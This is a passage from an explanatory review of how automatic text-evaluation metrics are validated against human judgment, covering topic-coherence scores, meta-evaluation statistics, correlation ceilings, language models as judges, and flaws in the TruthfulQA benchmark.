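| Automatic (NPMI) and human word intrusion, single topics | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Two groups of people on word intrusion, single topics | 0.74 | 0.77 |

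NPMI became the usual way to compare topic models, largely because of these system-level results. But each system-level correlation was calculated from nine models, all of types that existed in 2009. On single topics, NPMI agreed with human judges clearly less than the judges agreed with each other.

Word intrusion, the human test, can also miss flawed topics. Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, had two experts from the US National Institutes of Health judge 148 topics from medical research abstracts. The experts called 90 good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. Many of the flawed topics were "chained", which means that a shared word linked two separate ideas. For instance, "fatty" and "nucleic" both go with "acids" but have little to do with each other. Another chained topic joined cannabis research to an unrelated protein through the word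 "receptors", yet eight out of ten further experts still spotted the intruder, "virus".

Mimno and colleagues proposed a score that needs no outside text. For each pair of words in a topic, it takes the number of documents that contain both, adds 1, divides by the number that contain the higher-ranked word, and takes the logarithm. In one bad topic, "aging" appeared in 487 documents, and a little over 50 of them also contained "lifespan", so that pair scores about −2.2. None of the 487 contained "globin", a blood protein, so "aging" and "globin" score log(1/487), or about −6.2. Given a random good topic and a random flawed one, this score ranks the good one higher 87% of the time, compared with 64% for PMI. When the team built a topic model designed to raise the score and consulted the experts again, low scores still identified bad topics.

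A later score, Cv, also gives credit to related words that rarely appear together. *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures* (Röder, Both and Hinneburg, 2015) gives the example of two competing car brands. Few documents mention both brands, but each often occurs near words such as "road" and "speed". Cv therefore compares words by their associations with all the words in the topic.

### Applying the scores to neural models

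By 2021 many new topic models were neural networks, and their developers relied on coherence scores to show that the models were better than LDA. The forty papers that Hoyle and colleagues surveyed all claimed more coherent topics, but none included systematic human tests. The automatic scores were also hard to compare between papers. Only about a quarter of the papers stated which text they used to count words, and only five tuned all the models they compared. Several papers counted words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document, but nobody had checked this version of NPMI against human judgments.

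To make the missing comparison, Hoyle and colleagues fitted LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried the same number of settings for each model and kept the version of each with the highest NPMI. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic in each of two tasks, rating and word intrusion.

D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, with LDA second. The differences were much smaller in the human tests, where LDA did better on ratings and D-VAE on word intrusion. Average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. For individual topics, NPMI's correlation with human judgments was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, while one worker's correlation with the others averaged 0.75.

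The team also estimated how often a coherence score would mislead a researcher. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and tested for a significant difference in both the automatic and the human scores. When NPMI showed a significant difference, the human scores showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the task and the text behind the counts. Cv did better, but even its best version was wrong about a fifth of the time. When NPMI showed no significant difference, the human scores still differed in about half to three quarters of cases.

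Hoyle and colleagues attribute this to researchers validating the metric on older models and then applying it to neural ones. Many neural models use word vectors, which are mathematically close to tables of PMI. Such a model could therefore produce lists with high NPMI that reveal little about the documents. Some neural models also had NPMI values well above those in the original validation, so nobody knew whether higher scores still meant clearer topics.

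The topics on which NPMI and people differed most give a more concrete idea of what went wrong:

| First words of the topic | Model | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Workers who found the intruder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | D-VAE | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | LDA | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | D-VAE | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
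| city, mayor, state, new_york, new_york_city, officials | LDA | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The abbreviations in the first row come from company earnings reports, where they constantly occur together. This gives them a high NPMI score, but most readers don't know the terms. Workers said they were familiar with the words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% for D-VAE. When the team left out answers from workers who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose considerably, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

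The metric is less clearly at fault in the second row. "Bedroom" and "taxes" belong together in property listings, which the *New York Times* prints regularly, so the topic makes sense for that newspaper. A crowdworker who sees only the words can't know that. Hoyle and colleagues therefore doubt the human tests too, and argue that judges should be people who know the field and have a use for the topics.

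The change of model is probably not the whole explanation. Agreement on single topics was already modest in 2014, when all the models were of the older kind. As with ROUGE, much of the confidence in NPMI came from comparing models that differed considerably in quality.

### A specialised collection

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) tested coherence on a collection of 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, with philosophy students trained in the field as annotators. Five of them did word intrusion on topics from six kinds of model, each in three sizes.

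Cv scores differed most from the students' results for two of the newer models. Top2Vec had the highest Cv at every size, from 0.72 to 0.80, but the students found its intruders only 69% of the time, the lowest rate of the six models. BERTopic had the second-lowest Cv, from 0.52 to 0.62, but the students found its intruders 90% of the time, the highest rate. The students agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.69), so careless judging is unlikely to explain the difference.

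Intruders close in meaning to the topic were harder to find, and some models had more of them than others. Correcting for this did not change which models came first and last. Each model's result is still uncertain because it is based on few topics.

The other five students tested whether a model's topics differ from each other, which word intrusion does not measure. They saw eight words and had to say whether these came from one topic or two. The researchers made this difficult by mixing topics with similar meanings, and agreement among the students was low (kappa = 0.27). Top2Vec did best on this test, in line with the automatic measure of diversity, which is the share of top words that are not repeated across topics. An automatic score may therefore be a reasonable guide to one quality of a topic model but a poor guide to another.

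### Language models as topic raters

Coherence scores use only word counts, but a language model can be given the same instructions as a crowdworker. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the 300 topics from the 2021 study and had it do both tasks. The table shows correlations with people's scores for single topics. The last row is an estimate of how well people agree with each other.

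| Score | Rating | Word intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| NPMI | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Cv | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| People | 0.65 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT was clearly the best automatic rater, even though the figures for NPMI and Cv come from their best settings. On word intrusion, it was no better than the older scores. It found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they succeeded on different topics, so the similar averages don't mean that ChatGPT could replace the workers.

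Stammbach and colleagues also tried to use ChatGPT to choose the number of topics. For a collection of bills, its ratings of word lists suggested using 100 topics, but a model with 20 best matched the categories that people had given the bills. It worked better to have ChatGPT write a label for each of a topic's ten most typical documents and then check how often the labels agreed. This method suggested 20 topics. The team had developed the prompt on these bills, but the method also tracked human categories on Wikipedia articles, which they had not used to develop it.

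Other researchers have also moved from word lists to documents. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues) compares the words a topic model associates with a document to keywords from a language model. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that resembles how a social scientist uses a topic. An annotator reads 15 keywords and seven documents from the topic and writes a label for it, such as "modern artists". The annotator then reads seven more documents, which the topic model connects with the topic to varying degrees. The annotator rates how well each fits the label, from 1 to 5, and ranks them. The topic does well if the annotator's order matches the topic model's.

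On Wikipedia articles, LDA did better on this test than a newer neural model, which did better than BERTopic. This is striking because LDA dates from 2003, but the result comes from only eight topics per model.

The team gave the same task to several language models and estimated how often each would agree with the human annotators at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator did. When GPT-4o mini judged individual documents, the estimates were 56% to 68% on Wikipedia and 65% to 71% on bills. Larger open models did about as well, but a small one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, generally did poorly.

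Ranking whole topics from best to worst was harder. NPMI's ranking had no positive relationship with people's (tau between −0.18 and 0.01). The best language models reached about 0.5 on Wikipedia and 0.3 on bills. This is as good as one annotator's agreement with the others, but that is a low standard for this task because the agreement was only 0.34 to 0.41 on Wikipedia and 0.09 to 0.18 on bills.

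A substitute for one annotator also loses some of the information a group provides. When people in this study disagreed about a topic, it was often because the topic was too broad or mixed several themes, so their disagreement was a sign of a bad topic.

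## How a metric is tested against human judgement

Researchers in translation, summarisation and topic modelling test their metrics in much the same way. They call the procedure meta-evaluation, and it has four steps:

1. Collect outputs from several systems for the same inputs.
2. Have people score the outputs.
3. Score the same outputs with the metric.
4. Compare the two sets of scores, either for individual outputs or after averaging them for each system.

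As the tests of BLEU and ROUGE showed, the result depends on which systems and which judges take part.

### Measures of agreement

The most common way to compare the scores is to calculate a correlation. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls as the other rises. For human scores *h* and metric scores *m*, with averages h̄ and m̄, Pearson's correlation is

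r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) ÷ √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. If there are no ties, it carries the same information as Kendall's tau, because tau is twice the accuracy minus 1.

These measures can give very different verdicts on the same metric. Suppose that people and a metric score five systems:

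| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges | 73 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 20 |
| Metric | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 20 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.995, almost perfect, because both sets of scores put E far below the others. But the metric ranks the four good systems in the reverse of the human order. Spearman's correlation is therefore 0, and pairwise accuracy is 40% because only four of the ten pairs, those that include E, are in the right order.

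*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes how WMT, the translation competition, repeatedly changed the way it measures a metric's agreement with human judgement. WMT used Spearman's correlation until 2013, then switched to Pearson's because Spearman's penalises a metric as much for swapping two nearly equal systems as for swapping a good one and a bad one. In 2021 it adopted pairwise accuracy, partly because of outliers like E. This brought back the earlier problem, since pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between systems.

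Their own measure, soft pairwise accuracy, takes into account how clear each difference is. For systems A and B, a program goes through the test passages and randomly swaps the two systems' scores or leaves them alone. It then recalculates how far A's average is above B's. The value *p* is the share of 1,000 such shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If *p* is near 0, A is clearly better. If it is near 1, B is clearly better, and 0.5 means that the scores don't separate them. The program calculates one *p* from the human scores and one from the metric's, and the metric's credit for the pair is

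credit = 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs of systems. The table compares it with ordinary pairwise accuracy for three possible pairs.

| p from human scores | p from metric | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |

In the second row, both sets of scores show two nearly equal systems, so the metric receives only a small penalty for favouring the one that people scored slightly lower. In the third row, the metric is penalised for showing a clear winner where people found almost no difference. That penalty could be unfair if the difference is real and people judged too few translations to detect it.

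The soft version also separates metrics better. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so ordinary accuracy can take only 92 values. On one such test from 2022, 21 metrics received only 11 different scores, and five metrics had the same score. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric a different score. When Lavie and colleagues tried both measures on WMT's 2025 results, soft pairwise accuracy separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for ordinary accuracy.

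Individual outputs need a different treatment because people often give two of them the same score, while a metric that calculates to several decimal places almost never does. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives metrics credit for predicting ties and counts small differences in a metric's scores as ties. WMT used this method in 2025, comparing only translations of the same passage. Otherwise, a metric could do well just by giving low scores to every translation of a difficult passage.

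### Random error and bias

A metric can disagree with people on many individual outputs and still rank systems correctly, because averaging over many outputs reduces its random errors. Suppose system A's answer to every question is 2 points better than system B's, and the metric's score for each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20. On a single question, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28, so the metric picks the better answer only 53% of the time.

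Averaging over *n* questions divides the standard deviation by √n. With 1,000 questions, it falls to 0.9, less than half the 2-point difference, and the metric ranks A first 99% of the time.

Suppose the metric also gives B's answers 3 extra points, perhaps because B writes longer answers and the metric gives longer answers higher scores. The average difference becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so the worse system scores higher on average. The table shows how often the metric ranks A first.

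| Questions | Random error only | With a 3-point bias towards B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 49% |
| 100 | 76% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 13% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.02% |

More data makes the wrong ranking more certain. The bias is also hard to notice in tests on individual answers, where it lowers accuracy by only 4 points. A system-level test can expose the bias only if it includes systems like B. If the metric also gave A 3 extra points, the bias would cancel out and the ranking would be correct.

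A statistically significant difference on a metric doesn't mean that people would notice a difference. Lavie and colleagues estimated that a BLEU difference of 0.87 points has an 80% chance of being significant, but that it takes 3.0 points for an 80% chance that the difference in human scores is significant.

### The ceiling on correlation

Human scores contain random error too, so even a perfect metric would not correlate perfectly with them. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation that any metric could be expected to reach. A perfect metric would give each item its true score, meaning the average rating from an unlimited number of similar raters. The correlation between those true scores and the observed ones is

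ceiling = √reliability

To estimate the ceiling, Cumlin subtracts the part of the variance that comes from disagreement between raters. Suppose each item has three ratings, the items' average ratings have a variance of 1.0, and ratings of the same item have a variance of 1.2. Disagreement then contributes 1.2 ÷ 3 = 0.4 to the variance of the averages, which leaves 0.6 for true differences between items. Reliability is 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.6, and the ceiling is √0.6, or about 0.77.

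If the formula is right, the square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two runs of the same human evaluation. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of existing datasets into two groups. For film ratings, the correlation predicted from the first group's scores and the actual correlation between the groups were both 0.73. For one of two collections of speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the actual correlation was 0.30.

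Collecting more ratings raises the ceiling. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. Even a perfect metric could be expected to reach a correlation with the human ratings of at most about 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be above the expected maximum with one rating per image but unimpressive with twenty.

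The ceiling can also show when noisy ratings don't fully explain a low correlation. Cumlin looked at a program that predicts how good speech sounds. On clips with bursts of distortion, its correlation with listeners was only 0.39, but the ceiling was 0.70, so the program's own errors probably lowered the correlation too.

This ceiling differs from the level that a single person reaches, though researchers sometimes confuse the two. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compares language learners' fluency scores with the consensus of 80 trained raters. That consensus is so reliable that the ceiling is 0.99, but a single rater's correlation with it is only about 0.62. A program that reached 0.7 would do better than a typical rater but still be far below the ceiling.

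### Reliable judges who measure different things

A high ceiling shows only that judges are consistent, and they may still be judging the wrong thing. Narayanan compared ratings by a model judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with those of SummEval's three experts and five crowdworkers on the same 1,600 summaries. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on which quality of the summaries they were rating, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

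The crowdworkers partly agreed with each other. One worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The averaged ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, so the highest correlation a metric could be expected to reach with them is 0.91. A stronger judge model would probably not have matched the crowdworkers better. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

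Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in ratings depended on which system had written the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts but about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than expected by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which article the summary came from, which accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The workers may have been responding to the articles' subjects or difficulty. Their ratings can't be used to tell which system writes better summaries, and collecting more in the same way would not help.

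The study covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. Only the experts did a second round of rating, so the gap may come from the procedure rather than from expertise. The study also does not prove that the experts were right, although the small check by Kasai and colleagues supports them. The study would be hard to repeat on existing data because only one of the 13 resources for validating judges that Narayanan examined, SummEval, allowed two panels to be compared on individual outputs.

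### Replacing one annotator with a model

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no result for whether a model judge is good enough to use, which a correlation of 0.6 doesn't settle. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. Researchers then leave out one person at a time and check whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people.

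Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better with the other annotators 12 times, the person 20 times, and they tie on the other 68. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good on 80% of the items and the person on 88%. Because a model is much cheaper, the test allows it to be somewhat worse. The recommended allowance is 20 points for expert annotators, 15 for skilled non-experts and 10 for crowdworkers. With experts, the person's lead of 8 points is statistically significantly below 20, so the model wins this comparison. The model passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

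A model can therefore pass even if it agrees with the group a little less than the human members do. The test also rewards conformity, since Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority's label, even where the minority's is also plausible, and gives the average when the task is numerical rating.

They tried six models on ten datasets. With plain instructions, no model passed on SummEval or on MT-Bench, where people compare conversations with chatbots. When the prompt included four examples with human ratings, two models passed on SummEval. Results also varied within a task, so passing on one quality is little reason to trust a model on another. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

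The original test needs the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each of many random samples of the items, it takes three human ratings per item, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if disagreement grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

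With a standard prompt, 18 recent models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, but choosing the method after seeing the results makes the models look better than they are. The team could check the test itself on one dataset that had known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

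The test means less when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a lower alpha, which is a problem for open-ended questions because researchers often collect such preferences to evaluate them.

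### Items with several defensible ratings

Both tests compare a metric with what the annotators have in common. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues consider items for which a rater might find more than one rating reasonable. If the form allows only one, people and models may choose differently even when they find the same ratings reasonable.

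Suppose readers decide whether each of 100 explanations of the boy's lie is adequate. For 30 explanations, they find both "yes" and "no" defensible but choose "yes" because they have to pick one. Judge A sees the same ambiguity and chooses "no". Judge B misses the ambiguity and chooses "yes". If both judges match the readers on the other 70, A's agreement is 70% and B's is 100%. A researcher selecting by agreement would choose B, although A understood the explanations as the readers did.

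Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters mark every option they consider reasonable. A simpler fix for yes-or-no questions is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible. Either change lets researchers tell whether a judge interprets an item differently or only picks a different answer when more than one is defensible.

The validation method can affect which judge researchers select. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, compared five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected when a comment could have more than one reasonable rating. This result comes from a single task. Explanations and advice probably have at least as many borderline cases, but the effect there could be much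 larger or smaller.

### Validating a metric without people

All these methods need human ratings, which are scarce outside English. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) proposes testing metrics on artificial errors instead. A language model rewrites reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases. Nobody has to rate the texts because the intended level of damage is already known.

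To check the method, the team ranked several versions of seven metrics by how well they tracked the damage, then by how well they agreed with people on existing datasets. The correlation between the two rankings exceeded 0.9 for some sets of questions and answers in Czech and Slovak. For summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending largely on which model had done the damage. For four of the five translation pairs, it was between 0.27 and 0.54. The fifth pair, Czech to Ukrainian, reached 0.95, partly because the standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters and so failed so badly on Ukrainian that either method would have ranked it low.

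Artificial errors are probably most useful for catching metrics that miss obvious mistakes. They are less useful for testing whether a metric would recognise a good answer that differs in content from the reference, because every test text starts as a copy of the reference. Real systems may also make mistakes that the prompt does not describe.

The test may also be circular. If the same model creates the errors and judges them, it may do well because it creates the kinds of errors it can already recognise, and it would miss any kind that it also failed to create. Eigler and colleagues avoided this by testing only conventional metrics such as BLEU, chrF and COMET. Researchers who want to validate a model judge would at least need a different model to create the errors, and even two different models may miss the same errors if they were trained on similar text. For a new task or language, researchers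 may still need a small set of human ratings to check whether the artificial test is reliable.

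## Language models as judges of open-ended answers

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked language models 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A true answer can take many forms, so they read the models' answers and marked each one true or false themselves. They counted "No comment" as true, because it asserts nothing false, and marked separately whether an answer was informative. The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions.

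The team then trained a model, GPT-judge, to predict these verdicts. They took a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and trained it further on about 22,400 examples, each with a question, an answer and the label "true" or "false". The researchers had written about 6,900 of the answers as references, and the rest were models' answers that people had judged. GPT-judge agreed with people on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training.

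GPT-judge agreed with the human judges on 89.5% of the human participant's answers. Only 6% of those answers were false, so a program that called every answer true would have been right 94% of the time. GPT-judge must have rejected some true answers. It had been trained mostly on answers from models that were often wrong, and its accuracy on those models was a poor guide to its accuracy on a more truthful system.

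By February 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind GPT-judge, and other researchers trained a replacement based on Llama 2, an open model. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) compared this replacement's verdicts with people's on 400 answers in each of five languages. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71 in English but 0.20 in Basque. A newer judge, whose training also included machine-translated examples, reached 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque. The team chose that judge because it did best on these same answers, so the figures slightly overstate how well it agrees with people.

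### The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues also turned their true and false reference answers into a multiple-choice test. In the original version, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a reply, and the score is the true options' share of the total. Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe this as the most common automatic measure on leaderboards that include TruthfulQA, although its scores matched human judgments much less closely than their trained judge did.

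Other researchers gave models all the options at once and asked them to pick one. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on this kind of test without seeing the question. Several false options were often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was a good guess.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* responds to the old flaw with a version of the benchmark that has one true and one false option. The paper argues that models had probably not exploited the flaw, since nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the longer list. This is weak evidence, because guessing also scores higher with two options (50%, compared with 20% or less).

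The new version can also be solved without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options alone, and it picked the true one 83% of the time. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% with a formula using only six surface features, such as an answer's length and its number of negations. They report on the project's web page that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this gap is hard to avoid in a test about misconceptions, where "No" is often the right reply.

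Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most revealed the correct answer, which left 476 of 790. The formula does barely better than chance on these, but 14 models kept nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.915). The flaw may therefore affect scores more than comparisons between models.

TruthfulQA is still the standard test of truthfulness, and many evaluation suites include it. Its creators say it covers only a narrow aspect of truthfulness. They also thought the best model of early 2025 was close to human performance on the two-option version, so the benchmark may be of little further use for testing the strongest models.

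### How a prompted judge works

GPT-judge needed thousands of labelled answers before it could grade anything. A general-purpose language model needs only written instructions, called a prompt. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used a prompt with five parts to rate summaries:

1. The task, which is to rate one summary of a news article.
2. The criterion, such as coherence from 1 to 5, with a definition.
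3. Steps to follow, such as finding the article's main points and checking whether the summary covers them in a logical order.
4. The article and the summary.
5. A form with a blank for the score.

The model writes the third part, a set of steps, after reading the first two. These steps are worth checking because they can contain errors. In the paper's main illustration, one step asks for a score from 1 to 10, "where 1 is the lowest and 5 is the highest".

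Models usually reply with a whole number and often give the same one, such as 3, to most summaries. G-Eval gets finer scores from the way a model produces text. Before it writes each token (a word, part of a word or digit), a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. G-Eval weights each score by its probability:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

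Suppose the scores 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one summary, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the weighted scores are 3.2 and 2.8.

Liu and colleagues could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so they had it answer 20 times and used the share of replies that gave each score. With an open model, researchers can read the probabilities from a single pass. When Narayanan did this with Qwen2.5, the five score digits together always had at least 99.97% of the probability, so ignoring other possible replies made almost no difference.

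G-Eval's written steps and use of probabilities improved its agreement with experts less than using a better model did. On SummEval, its scores for individual summaries had an average rank correlation with the experts' scores of 0.514 with GPT-4 as the judge and 0.401 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's result fell to 0.500 without the written steps and to 0.502 without the probabilities. ROUGE-2 reached 0.205, and UniEval, an earlier trained metric, reached 0.474.

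A judge can compare two answers instead of scoring one. *PopAlign* (2024) reprints a prompt that instructs GPT-4 to answer the user's question itself, compare candidates A and B with its own answer, and correct any mistakes. GPT-4 then picks a verdict on a scale from A being significantly better to B being significantly better, with a tie in the middle. Writing an answer first gives the judge something to check against, but if that answer is wrong, the judge may mark down a correct candidate.

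A judge's choice between two answers can also depend on which comes first. Suppose a judge clearly prefers system A's answer in 35 of 100 pairs and system B's in 25, and picks whichever comes first in the other 40. A wins 75 to 25 if its answers always come first, but loses 65 to 35 if B's do. The usual solution is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. That gives A 35 wins, B 25 wins and 40 ties, but doubles the number of judgments. Choosing the order at random needs only one judgment per pair and is fair on average, but some individual verdicts will still depend on the order.

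### Checking an answer against a known one

A judge's task is much easier when the prompt includes a correct answer, as in answer matching. Chandak and colleagues compared matching with multiple choice and other methods, including a judge that did not see the correct answer. The table shows how well each method agreed with a rule-based checker on their mathematics problems, after correcting for chance agreement.

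| Method | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters), with the correct answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the correct answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model labels each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

A small model that had the correct answer did far better than a model almost 400 times its size that didn't.

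The team found the same pattern on questions with answers in ordinary language. They graded 800 responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Small matchers agreed with people almost as well as two people agreed with each other, and recent larger ones were within the range of human agreement. When strong models judged without the correct answer, over 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

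People had graded these responses by comparing them with the reference, as the matchers did. If a reference was wrong, a judge that graded the response correctly would have been marked wrong. This probably gave matching a small advantage, but it can hardly explain such large differences.

The choice of method also affected how the models ranked. Some open models, such as a version of Llama trained on another model's output, fell several places when they had to answer freely, while several commercial chat models rose. Evaluating 17 models by matching cost no more than using multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher. The models wrote longer replies when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one, and the extra text cost more than the matching.

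Matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking it directly. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for any network containing a loop. Checking an answer for a loop is easy, but deciding whether two large networks are the same can be very hard. Essays and advice have many good answers, so a judge needs a rubric or has to rely on its own standard of quality.

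### Judging quality without a reference

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave language models the same instructions and questions as human judges. Three English teachers and four models rated 200 stories written by people and 200 written by GPT-2 on a scale from 1 to 5, as in Karpinska and colleagues' earlier study. The table shows average ratings from the teachers and three of the models.

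| Judge | Cohesiveness, human-written | Cohesiveness, GPT-2 | Likability, human-written | Likability, GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers | 4.29 | 3.19 | 3.78 | 2.59 |
| ChatGPT | 3.55 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.59 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 3.99 | 3.84 |
| text-curie-001 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.85 | 2.86 |

ChatGPT and the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 rated the human-written stories higher, as the teachers did. The weaker text-curie-001, also an older OpenAI model, did not rate the two kinds of story differently. But text-davinci-003's likability ratings for the two kinds differed by only 0.15 points, while the teachers' differed by 1.19. ChatGPT sometimes answered that an AI can't experience enjoyment instead of rating likability, and it gave violent or rude stories low ratings.

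Ranking the systems was easy in this test because there were only two sources of stories, and one was much worse. On individual stories, text-davinci-003 agreed only weakly with the teachers' average, with a tau between 0.12 and 0.43. For the cohesiveness of human-written stories, tau was 0.18, which means the model put about 59% of untied pairs in the same order as the teachers did. The teachers didn't agree much with each other either. Their alpha was at most 0.33 on any quality, so even a very good judge could not have matched their ratings closely.

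Zheng and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) did the most to establish model judges for chatbots. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. According to *InspectorRAGet* (2024), 58 experts compared models' answers in the study, and GPT-4 agreed with them over 80% of the time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that this is comparable to the reported agreement between people. If each of two answers wins half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, so 80% agreement is a kappa of 0.60. This is high enough to make the judge useful for comparing chatbots, though it would still disagree with a person on one verdict in five.

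Results for one kind of question don't transfer reliably to others, so a researcher with a new task can't rely on the MT-Bench result. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared model judges with people across 20 evaluation tasks. Yang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that model judges can reproduce human judgements on some criteria but vary substantially between tasks.

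*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges in a case where nobody knows the right ranking. Five small open models answered questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit that ask for opinions or experiences. Three judge models from other developers rated the answers to 1,000 questions for relevance and for how well they reflected the replies of Reddit users. As a control, the judges also rated answers that belonged to a different question.

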